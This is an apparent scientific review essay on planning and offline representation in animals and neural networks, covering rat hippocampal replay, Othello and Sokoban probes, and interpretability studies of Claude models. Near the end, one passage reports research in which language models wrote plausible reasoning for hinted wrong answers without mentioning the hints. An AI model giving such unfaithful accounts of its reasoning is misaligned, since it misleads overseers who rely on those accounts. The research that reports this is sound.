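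In 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues tested how chimpanzees deal with conflicting evidence about which of two boxes holds food. The chimpanzees changed their choice when stronger evidence pointed to the other box, or when they discovered that their original evidence was misleading. A preference that simply grew with each clue would respond less well to the discovery that an earlier clue was misleading. The chimpanzees therefore seem to retain some information about why they favoured a box. A planner could use such information to withdraw a supposition that has turned out to be false.

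### One choice, several mechanisms

Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of choice, even a well-understood one, and an observer who saw only the choices would have no reason to suspect the difference. Seed and colleagues describe starlings that learned about one key when hungry and another when partly full. The first key delivered food after 15 seconds and the second after 10, yet the starlings later preferred the first. The timing of their pecks showed that they knew both delays accurately, so they had apparently attached a higher value to the key that had helped them when they were hungrier. Locusts show a similar preference between two smells, but in locusts hunger seems to change how the smell receptors respond.

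In principle, a Moore machine with enough states can reproduce any finite record of behaviour, whatever mechanism produced it. But a list of ready-made responses is an implausible explanation of some successes, because neither evolution nor training can have prepared a rat specifically for a food that became worthless yesterday, or a crow for a sequence it has never seen. An animal that succeeds in such a case must have combined information it acquired separately. Its behaviour can therefore exclude particular simple mechanisms, but does not show whether the animal ran a world model offline or got the answer in some other way.

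Tolman studied rats that stop at a junction and look down one path, then the other, before choosing. They may be comparing the results of two imagined runs, or two competing responses may be nearly equal in strength. Their head movements would look the same in either case, so researchers have recorded brain activity in rats while they hesitate.

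## Brain recordings of places and actions that are not present

Most of these recordings come from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that mammals need for remembering places and events. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some of its neurons fire mainly when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells. A cell's place field is the area where it fires. A running rat passes through one field after another, so its place cells fire in the order of its route. When the same cells fire in that order while the rat sits still, they may represent a route it is not taking.

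### Working out a place from the firing of cells

Researchers who know the place field of every cell they record can work backward from the firing to the place. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, describe a common method. They first measured f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, the average rates at which each cell fired when the moving rat was at place x. They then took a short time window of length τ, counted the spikes n₁, n₂ and so on from each cell, and calculated a score for every place:

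- U(x) = f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × … × e^(−τ[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …])

The probability of each place is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The method assumes that the cells fire independently, that each fires at random around its average rate, and that every place is equally likely beforehand.

Suppose a maze has a stem, a left arm and a right arm. One cell fires 20 times a second in the left arm and once a second elsewhere, and a second cell does the same for the right arm. In a 20-millisecond window, the first cell fires twice and the second not at all. The left arm scores 20² × e^(−0.42), or about 263, while the right arm scores 0.66 and the stem 0.96. The left arm therefore has a 99% probability, even if a camera shows the rat on the stem.

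But two stray spikes would have given the same result, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the formula always gives a most likely place. Decoding alone cannot distinguish random firing from a genuine representation, as Johnson (2008) points out in *On the use of cognitive maps*. Researchers therefore look for sequences in which the decoded place moves smoothly. They also shuffle the data, for example by assigning the place fields to the wrong cells, to see how often such sequences arise by chance.

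### Looking ahead at a junction

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, decoded location from the CA3 activity of rats in two mazes. One maze had four T-junctions in a row, and the correct series of turns changed each day. The other had a single junction, and a low or high tone indicated which side would have food. At the junctions, the decoded location swept ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other, and it moved ahead of the rat more often than behind it. Johnson adds that the sweeps accompanied the back-and-forth looking that Tolman had studied, and that they depended on the task and the rat's experience.

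Two imagined runs would produce this pattern, but it is not obvious why two competing urges to turn would. The sweeps show that the hippocampus represents each path, but not that the rat compares what is at the end of each. The representations are also cued, in Gärdenfors's sense, because the rat is standing at the junction.

The hippocampus can represent possible paths even when a rat does not hesitate. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from rats that approached a fork at up to about 50 centimetres per second. The electrical activity of a moving rat's hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Some cells for the left arm fired on every other cycle, and cells for the right arm fired on the cycles in between, so each arm was represented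 for about 125 milliseconds at a time. When the arm was decoded from all the recorded cells together, it changed every cycle for at least four cycles in a row in 141 periods. In 93 of these, this regularity was unlikely to be due to chance.

The decoded arm did not reliably predict which way the rat would turn, so the alternation looks more like a representation of the options than of a decision.

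The timing within each theta cycle may help solve a problem with Grush's emulator, whose equations use one quantity for both the real position and the imagined one. In the first half of a cycle, place cells mostly represent where the rat is. In the second half, they can represent places ahead, including the arm the rat will not choose. Another part of the brain could in principle use this timing to tell a supposed position from the actual one. According to *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021), the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex both represent future paths, and they keep these paths separate by using alternate theta cycles.

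### Routes in a tenth of a second

When a rat stops to eat or rest, its hippocampus produces brief bursts of very fast electrical waves called sharp-wave ripples. During many of them, place cells fire in the same order as when the rat runs a route, but much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay. Johnson shows an example in which the firing sequence for a whole maze lasted 220 milliseconds, though a rat takes 10 to 12 seconds to run the maze.

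Pfeiffer and Foster asked whether such sequences could represent a journey the rat was about to make. They trained four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in its floor. The rat first had to search for chocolate milk in a randomly chosen well. It could then find more in a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day but moved the next day. For the first 19 trials of a day, the random well was always a new one, so each journey home had a new combination of start and goal.

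Pfeiffer and Foster found between 144 and 373 route-like sequences per session while the rats were still. The sequences lasted about 104 milliseconds on average and covered 40 to 199 centimetres. None of the 2,028 sequences was likely to be due to chance. When the rat was away from home, the sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also matched the path the rat took next better than the path it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. Rats were no more likely to be facing the home well at these moments, so the sequences did not simply represent whatever lay in front of the rat.

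Other sequences follow routes the animal has never taken. In 2010, Anoopum Gupta and colleagues recorded from rats that ran up the middle of a maze and then around a loop on the left or right. Some replays crossed directly from one loop to the other, although the rats had never made that journey. The recombination is modest, since every part of the route was familiar. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) cites further work in which replay represented places that rats could see but not reach.

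The best candidates for detached representations are replays of an environment the animal is no longer in. In 2009, Mattias Karlsson and Loren Frank found that rats in one environment replayed routes through another that they had visited earlier. The rat's surroundings need not contain any cue to the place it is representing. However, what starts a particular replay is mostly unknown, and a sequence that arose at random would be uncued but useless to the rat.

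### Activating a distant place for a reward

Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, tested whether rats can control which place they represent. A rat in a harness stood on a large ball and rolled it to move through a virtual arena, reaching one visible goal after another. After about 40 minutes, the researchers trained an artificial neural network to estimate the rat's position from its recorded hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the ball. After that, the rat could move through the arena only by producing the hippocampal activity associated with other places.

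Three rats managed this, and a fourth failed. Those three took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when they ran there, although the equipment added a few seconds. They often kept running on the disconnected ball, but in 10 of 161 trials they reached the goal while keeping still.

In a second task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and its brain activity moved a virtual object. The rat received its reward for as long as the object touched the goal. Lai and colleagues found 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which the ball hardly moved. In 34 of them, the rat was moving the object to the goal or holding it there, once for 44 seconds. Performance was the same when the researchers removed brief bursts like those in replay from the data, so such bursts did not explain these results.

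Here the representation of a place was clearly decoupled from being there and from running there, but not from the senses, since the rats could see the goal and usually turned toward it. They also saw the effect of their brain activity at every moment and could correct it.

Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, 2025) removed these aids. Six rats explored a Y-shaped maze and then stayed near its centre, where they could not see the ends of the arms. When a rat's place cells represented the target, which was the end of one arm, a tone sounded and the rat could collect food where it was. The target arm changed every three days, and nothing in the maze marked it. All six rats learned to earn the maximum number of rewards in a session, though some did so much more often than others. They represented the target about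 twice as often as in sessions where they had earned food by turning their heads. In 65% to 75% of the rewarded events, the activity represented only the target or jumped there from the rat's position. It passed along the whole arm in 1% to 4%.

Both groups of researchers describe this control as deliberate. However, reward may just make a brain state more frequent, as it does with lever-pressing. This could reasonably explain Coulter and colleagues' results, because the same state earned food for three days. It fits Lai and colleagues' experiment less well, because each new goal required a different pattern of activity and the rats had little training. But as they note, nobody knows whether rats can control ordinary replay, and similar fast sequences occur in sleep.

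### Interrupting the ripples

In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples to test whether rats use representations of distant places or whether these are only a by-product. Their maze had three parallel arms joined at one end, like a letter W. After visiting an outer arm, a rat had to return to the middle arm and then go to the other outer arm. Each time a ripple began, a computer triggered an electrical pulse that disrupted it. Control rats received the pulses slightly later, outside the ripples.

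The rats without normal ripples learned the first rule as well as the control rats but made more mistakes with the second. The second rule requires a rat to remember where it has just been and choose where to go next, so the experiment does not show whether the rats had trouble remembering or planning. In 2019, Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues instead used light to prolong ripples, and rats did better at a similar task.

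These methods change every ripple, regardless of which route the place cells are replaying. They may also miss some replay. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports replays that occurred without a ripple, so interrupting a rat's ripples may not stop all of its replay.

Better evidence that the content matters comes from a 2015 experiment by Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues. They chose one place cell in a sleeping mouse and, whenever the cell fired, stimulated a part of the brain where stimulation acts as a reward. When the mouse woke up, it went directly to that cell's place field. While asleep, it had learned to value a place from the activity of a cell that represented it. This shows that place-cell activity represents a place for the mouse's own brain and not only in the researchers' calculations, but it does not show that mice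 normally use such activity to plan.

The hippocampus is not necessary for every new route either. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals could take new routes to a goal that stayed in one place even when their hippocampus was not working. Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well daily partly because earlier work suggested that a changing goal was more likely to require the hippocampus.

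### Past goals and coming choices

Gillespie and colleagues designed a task to test whether replay before a choice is related to that choice. Their maze had eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. The rat had to find this arm and return to it on later trials. After 4 to 15 visits the reward moved, and the rat had to search again. Before each choice, it had to wait at a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

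The rats mostly replayed old goals and places they had not visited lately. If they had been planning, they should have replayed the arm they were about to choose, or at least the main options. While they were searching, the previous goal accounted for about 20% of their replays of arms, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. On many trials, they never replayed the arm they then chose. They also replayed the correct arm at least as often before errors as before correct choices. They stopped visiting an old goal within a few trials of its last reward, but kept replaying it while they found and used at least two more goals.

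This suggests that Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences might reflect a tendency to replay rewarded places, since the home well was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had received the most reliable rewards. In the eight-arm maze, replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after the rat had received about five rewards there. However, Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences also matched the rat's next path when it was not going home, which this tendency would not predict.

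The tasks may also have made different demands. A rat in the open arena had to find its way between two wells in a new combination. In Gillespie and colleagues' maze, the rat only had to remember which arm to enter and run straight down it, so it might have had little use for replaying a route. Gillespie and colleagues also accept that another part of the brain could pick out the useful replays and ignore the rest, though they know of no evidence for this.

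Their study examined replay during ripples, so it does not show what the sweeps at a junction are for. The sweeps occur when the hippocampus is in a different state, closer to the moment of choice.

### Replay as practice

Replay that does not match the animal's next choice could still improve stored values that the animal will need later, as imagined experience does in Sutton's Dyna. Johnson describes a simulation of the four-junction maze in which a learner that replayed its experience reduced its errors faster than one that did not.

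In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw worked out which experiences such an agent should replay first. They multiplied gain, which is how much more reward the agent could expect from a place after updating its values there, by need, which is how often it expects to be in that place. If practising the turn at a junction would raise the expected reward by 2 and the agent expects to return there three times, the replay is worth 6. If the agent will never return, the replay is worth nothing, however large the gain. The theory predicts replay of coming routes before a journey, because need is high there, and backward replay after a reward, because gain is highest at the places leading to it. Rats show both patterns. It is less clear why they would gain much from replaying an old goal after they have stopped going there.

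Gillespie and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that replay keeps important or neglected memories from fading. Diekmann, Cheng and Piray (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, also model replay without calculating future benefit. In their model, the chance of replaying an experience depends on how strong it is, how similar it is to what the model has just replayed, and whether the model has replayed it recently. These rules still produce sequences that the simulated animal never experienced. Replaying familiar places in a new order is therefore not enough to show that an animal is planning.

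The dispute is still open. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, a 2018 review by Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, found support for a role in both memory and decisions. *The hippocampus as a generative model*, a later review, gives more weight to the work of Gillespie and colleagues and suggests that replay trains an internal model for future use rather than determining the next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) tries to explain the many oddities of replay as effects of how memories reactivate one another.

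Replay for practice may not require the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) taught mice a skill and then found replay of it in the striatum, a region involved in habits and movement. The replay occurred independently of the hippocampus, and its content predicted how much the mice later improved. If most replay is practice, the animal is still using internal information offline, but it may not be choosing anything at the time.

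### When sleeping cats get up

An animal that runs through actions internally must have some way to avoid performing them. Evidence for this comes from REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements in which people often have vivid dreams. The brain's motor areas are active during REM sleep, but most of the body's muscles are limp. A group of neurons in the pons, part of the brainstem, sets off signals that inhibit the motor neurons of the spinal cord. Commands from the brain still reach these motor neurons but usually produce no more than a twitch. The hippocampus is also active, and in 2001 Kenway Louie and Matthew Wilson found that its activity in rats during REM sleep replayed an earlier run at about the original speed, sometimes for minutes.

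In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Michel Jouvet reported that after he damaged a small area of the pons in cats, they still entered REM sleep but no longer went limp. They raised their heads, got up, and seemed to stalk or attack prey that was not there, while ignoring real objects placed in front of them.

The activity that drove these movements evidently did not depend on the mechanism that normally blocks them. The cats also remained unresponsive to what was in front of them after losing the block on movement. Ignoring input and blocking output therefore seem to be separate functions in the brain, as in Grush's design.

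It is less certain that the cats were acting out dreams, because cats cannot report what they dream. Adrian Morrison and colleagues later found that the behaviour depended on exactly where the damage was. Some cats only lifted their heads or moved their legs, while others attacked. The damage may therefore have released certain instinctive movements as well as removing the block.

In 1986, Carlos Schenck, Mark Mahowald and colleagues reported on patients who punched, kicked or leapt out of bed during REM sleep. When they woke, they often described a dream that fitted the movements, such as fighting off an attacker. More selective experiments on rats point to the same mechanism as in Jouvet's cats. In 2017, Sara Valencia Garcia and colleagues used a genetic method to silence the signals from one type of neuron in the pons. The rats still had REM sleep but lost much of their paralysis and made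 abnormal movements.

This mechanism cannot explain why a waking rat stays in place during replay, because a rat that pauses to eat is not paralysed. Its place cells may represent a route without producing commands to run along it.

Motor areas can be active without moving the body, even when there is no general block on their output. In 2014, Matthew Kaufman and colleagues studied monkeys that knew where they would have to reach but were waiting for a signal to start. Suppose one neuron makes a muscle contract and another relaxes it by the same amount. If both fire faster together, their effects cancel and the muscle does nothing. While the monkeys prepared to move, activity in their motor cortex changed mostly in combinations that cancelled out like this. When they started to reach, it changed in combinations that did not cancel out. This corresponds to a Moore machine whose readout function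 gives the same action, keeping still, for many different internal states. Such a system can represent a movement without carrying it out and needs no extra part to hold the movement back.

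## Evidence from inside trained neural networks

Neuroscientists can record from only a small sample of an animal's neurons, and most of their methods for disturbing those neurons are crude. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can record the activity of every unit, change any part of the network, and run the same input again. They can therefore test separately whether the network contains a piece of information and whether that information affects the network's behavior.

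### Reading a state and changing it

The activity of one layer of a network is a list of numbers, h. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from this list, such as the colour of a disc on a board. A linear probe gives each possible value k a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers, and picks the value with the highest score:

- score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ

A successful probe is weak evidence by itself that a network represents a variable. The input may already contain the information, and even an untrained network passes some of it on. A probe with enough adjustable weights can also compute the variable on its own. And a network can contain information that never affects its output.

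Researchers can check for the first two problems by training the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input. To check for the third, they intervene on the activity so that the probe would give a different value, for example by adding a multiple of wₖ to h, and see whether the output changes to match. In a variant called activation patching, they replace the activity at one point with activity recorded while the network processed a different input. A large enough disturbance will usually change the output, so the output has to change in the way expected from the new value.

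A variable can pass both tests and still represent only the present, but planning also requires information about what would follow an action. The best-known experiment concerns a representation of the present.

### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of games. Each transcript was a series of arbitrary symbols, one for each square played, and the model learned to predict the next symbol. Nobody gave it the rules or any information about the layout of the board.

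One copy of the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. The probe errors below are for the layer where each probe had the lowest error.

| Network | Illegal moves predicted | Squares wrong, linear probe | Squares wrong, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
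| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong on 47% of squares. The probe on the untrained network is wrong on only 25.4%, although the network has learned nothing, so 25.4% is the baseline for judging probes on trained networks.

Li and colleagues then altered the network's activity to change the probe's reading of one square, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never processed a game that led to such a board, so memorised games cannot explain these predictions.

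*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe can recover the board if it reads each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A nonlinear probe had seemed necessary before. Researchers could then change a square just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with a method that doesn't rely on labelled examples.

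The board representation has some robust tracking, since different series of moves can lead to the same position. It also has limited response breadth, since one disc can make several moves legal or illegal, but the network only ever predicts a move. The representation is not detached, because the transcript triggers it. These experiments give no evidence that the network works out which board would result from a move it has not yet made. The representation meets the weaker definition of a world model that Li later proposed with Viégas and Wattenberg.

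### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A probe can find only what researchers think to look for. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues instead asked whether any single map fits all of a network's predictions. If one does, the network should predict the same set of possible onward journeys after two routes that end at the same junction, and a different set after routes that end at different junctions.

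Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always predicted turns that a driver could legally make. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these predictions contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. Vafa told MIT News that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. This is the same kind of test as blocking a rat's usual path. A driver with a correct map would have gone round the closures.

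A network trained on random routes handled detours much better. Similarly, when the researchers applied their test to the two Othello networks, they found that the one trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while the one trained on championship games did not. This agrees with the probe results, in which the championship network's board was wrong on almost one square in ten. Experts' games and efficient taxi routes cover only a small part of what is possible, so a network can predict them well without learning the rest. Whether a network acquires a coherent model therefore depends on its training data as well as its architecture.

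In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet. The law of gravity implied by its answers made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems they used.

Some researchers think such networks consist largely of local rules. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others examined how the Othello network computes its representation of the board. They found neurons that each seemed to apply a narrow rule, for example that if someone has just played on a certain square and the squares between it and a certain disc are occupied, that disc has changed colour. Their best guess was that the whole representation is the sum of many such rules. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how language models do arithmetic.

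This view is compatible with the interventions, which show that the board representation affects the predictions but don't show how the network computes that representation. The view suggests that such a network will fail in situations its rules do not cover, which is where a planner most needs its model. The taxi networks are not a counterexample to the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because a network that fails when a few streets are closed is not competent at a wide range of goals.

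### Plans in a network with no built-in model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull, so pushing a box into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well although its designers gave it no world model or search procedure. Its network has three layers with lasting internal states, which it updates three times before each move.

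The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They looked for two variables at every square of the grid: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes predicted both variables far more accurately from the agent's internal state than from the picture of the grid.

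The decoded variables, drawn as arrows on the grid, form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples the agent begins with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, and replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stay still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate. The agent also solved more levels after such a wait, and this benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the plan representations.

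To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for a move along the long route to that route's first square. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. In 200 other levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along the longer of two routes, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in only 4% to 34%.

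These results show that the plans exist and affect behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples of plans changing. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later traced some of the connections that extend a route from one square to the next, and interpreted them as a learned model of transitions. But they found that the network dealt with each box separately and had no unified representation of the position.

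The agent represents moves it has not made and box positions that do not yet exist. It can hold these representations while standing still, but it has no mechanism of its own for withholding movement, so Bush and colleagues had to impose one. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier reported that a similar agent often makes useless moves at the start of a level, and makes fewer if given extra time to compute first. These moves apparently give it more time to compute. The grid in front of the agent also triggers every plan, so the plans are not detached in Gärdenfors's sense.

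In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found a simpler kind of look-ahead in the chess program Leela. They removed its search and studied only the network that suggests moves. In puzzles whose solution takes several moves, they altered the network's activity at the square where the player's second move would end. This reduced the probability of the correct first move much more than altering most other squares did. A probe could identify the second move with 92% accuracy in positions with one clear best line. In 2025, Diogo Cruz reported signs of look-ahead as far as seven moves in the same network, though they varied greatly between positions. Bush and colleagues point out that the 2024 study did not examine whether the network plans in the fuller sense. Leela's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, learned by imitating the results of a search, so it had unusually good examples of looking ahead.

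### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes one word or part of a word at a time, sometimes represents possible rhymes for the second line of a couplet before writing that line, rather than finding a rhyme only when it reaches the end. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the features for "rabbit" and "habit", patterns of activity that usually go with one concept each, were already active at the line break. Suppressing these two features and activating the one for "green" changed the probability of the final word accordingly. The same intervention at any other point in the text had no effect.

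They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published cases are ones where the method worked. *What's the Plan?*, a 2026 study of many other models, used a simpler method to change the rhyme a model goes on to produce.

Even when researchers can read a coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, the model may not use that information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. In every other model it had almost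 no effect, while patching activity at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models seem to get the rhyme from that word when they generate the rhyming word, without using the information at the line break.

Even a rhyme the model chooses early might affect only the final word. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore proposes a stricter test, in which the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, such as writing "an" instead of "a" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

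A planned rhyme represents something absent, since the word is not yet in the text, and the model can maintain this representation while writing several other words before the rhyme. The first line still cues the representation, however. The absent thing is also unusual because it is part of the model's own future output.

### One state, many uses

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for states in Anthropic's models that are available for many purposes. The title refers to global workspace theory, the theory in neuroscience that the brain makes information available for report and reasoning by broadcasting it to many areas at once.

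Their method measures how a small change in a layer's activity would shift the model's final activity, at that point in the text and at every later point. The average over 1,000 texts is a matrix J. Multiplying the activity h by J, and then by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for tokens, gives

- scores = W J h

The highest-scoring tokens are those that h makes the model more likely to write at some point, though not necessarily next. Around 25 are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in activity.

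One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps could also change a model's plan for the end of a couplet. One model was going to write "coming fight" but wrote "morning light" after the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it.

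The most direct test of response breadth applied the same swap to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's internal state, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Animal experiments can usually only suggest that one internal state underlies several kinds of behaviour, whereas here the researchers changed the state and several answers changed with it. However, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

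Other information in the same model has a narrower use. When the model was given a Spanish passage and its internal representation of "Spanish" was replaced with "French", it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It must use a separate source of information about the language to continue the text, much as a frog uses different visual information to catch prey and to avoid obstacles. One network can therefore have both broadly and narrowly used states, even about the same fact.

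The models can also hold a representation without acting on it. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers, and the copied sentence did not change. Neither word is in the instruction, so the model computed them internally. But the instruction had just triggered the computation, so Gärdenfors would call the result cued. A stricter test is hard to imagine, since a language model always works from some text.

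Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can identify only single-token concepts and that some of its readings make no sense. The success rates also come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, comment on the study from outside Anthropic, but the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

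### Detecting a planted state

Researchers have also tested whether a model can detect concepts planted in its activity. They tell the model that they may have injected a "thought", and on some trials they add the pattern for a concept such as text in capital letters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said it had detected a thought and named it correctly. It did so before the planted pattern had affected its output in a way that would have let it guess the concept from its own words. According to Anthropic's summary, even the best settings produced this result only about 20% of the time.

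Planting a pattern might simply make a model more likely to answer yes, so the test needs trials with no planted concept. The model must also name the right concept as well as report noticing one. In a related experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, models named the planted concept in most trials. But the researchers had begun the models' answers for them with a statement that they had detected something, so the result shows only that the models could name the concept.

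In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in a smaller open model, Qwen-32B, while it was processing earlier text. The model's default answer was that nothing had been planted, and its detection rate was 0.3%, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded toward the output. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been planted, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would have given about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally common.

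These models have some information about their own internal states, which amounts to a limited self-model, but the experiments do not show that they use it unprompted. Gurnee and colleagues found one possible sign of such use when they told a model not to think of something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared anyway. A word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, compared with 17% in a version of the model that had not been trained to be an assistant. The model may have been monitoring its own thinking, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced these words.

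### Whether written reasoning is internal

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of steps before it has to write something. It can take more by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the states their method had identified, Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once.

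Such writing lasts, can concern absent things, and can guide many later steps. Whether it is internal depends on where one draws the boundary around the Moore machine. If the agent is the network alone, writing is an action, reading is sensing, and the text is like the traveller's note in her diary. If the agent is the network together with its private notes, the text is part of the agent's state. The agent can then consider deleting a file without deleting it, because nothing reaches the outside world until it sends a command. The second boundary seems reasonable when only the model reads the notes before it acts. Notes still cannot fully replace internal representation, because the network has to connect the words with what they are about, and it also carries forward activity from earlier tokens without ever putting that activity into words.

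Written plans have the same weakness as probes, because a model can write a plan without using it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models hints that favoured a wrong answer, and the models often wrote plausible reasoning for that answer without mentioning the hints. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks this changed the final answer, which shows that the model was relying on what it had written. On others, its answers barely changed.

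## Whether the requirements can be stated without presupposing consciousness

Researchers who cut a model's written reasoning short, or swap one planned rhyme for another, need to know only the causes and effects of the model's internal states, not whether it feels anything. If every requirement for decoupled representation can be defined this way, an engineer can check a design against the requirements without a theory of consciousness. Some philosophers think such definitions still presuppose consciousness, because words such as "represent", "goal" and "belief" already imply it.

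### Defining the parts by what they do

A definition by causal role specifies what causes a state and what effects it has. Each of the usual candidate requirements has such a definition, but most of the definitions contain a term that needs explaining.

| Part | Definition by causal role | Still to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting internal state | The next state depends on the old state as well as on the input. | Nothing |
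| Robust tracking | Several different cues put one component into the same state. | What the component tracks |
| Response breadth | The action that follows varies with the state of other components. | Which of those components are motives |
| Detachment | Other internal states can activate the component when the input carries no information about what it represents. | What it represents |
| Offline use | The process runs while sensory input does not affect it and its commands do not reach the muscles. | Nothing |
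| World model | Given a state and an action, the component yields a prediction that the system can use. | What makes the prediction right or wrong |
| Planning | The system generates and orders possible actions, evaluates their predicted results, and acts accordingly. | What makes something its goal |
| Self-model | The component carries information about the system's own body, actions or states and helps to control them. | What makes it a representation |

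The middle column does not mention experience, so any unnoticed assumption of consciousness must be in the right-hand column. Whether it contains one depends on what makes a state about something and what makes an outcome a goal.

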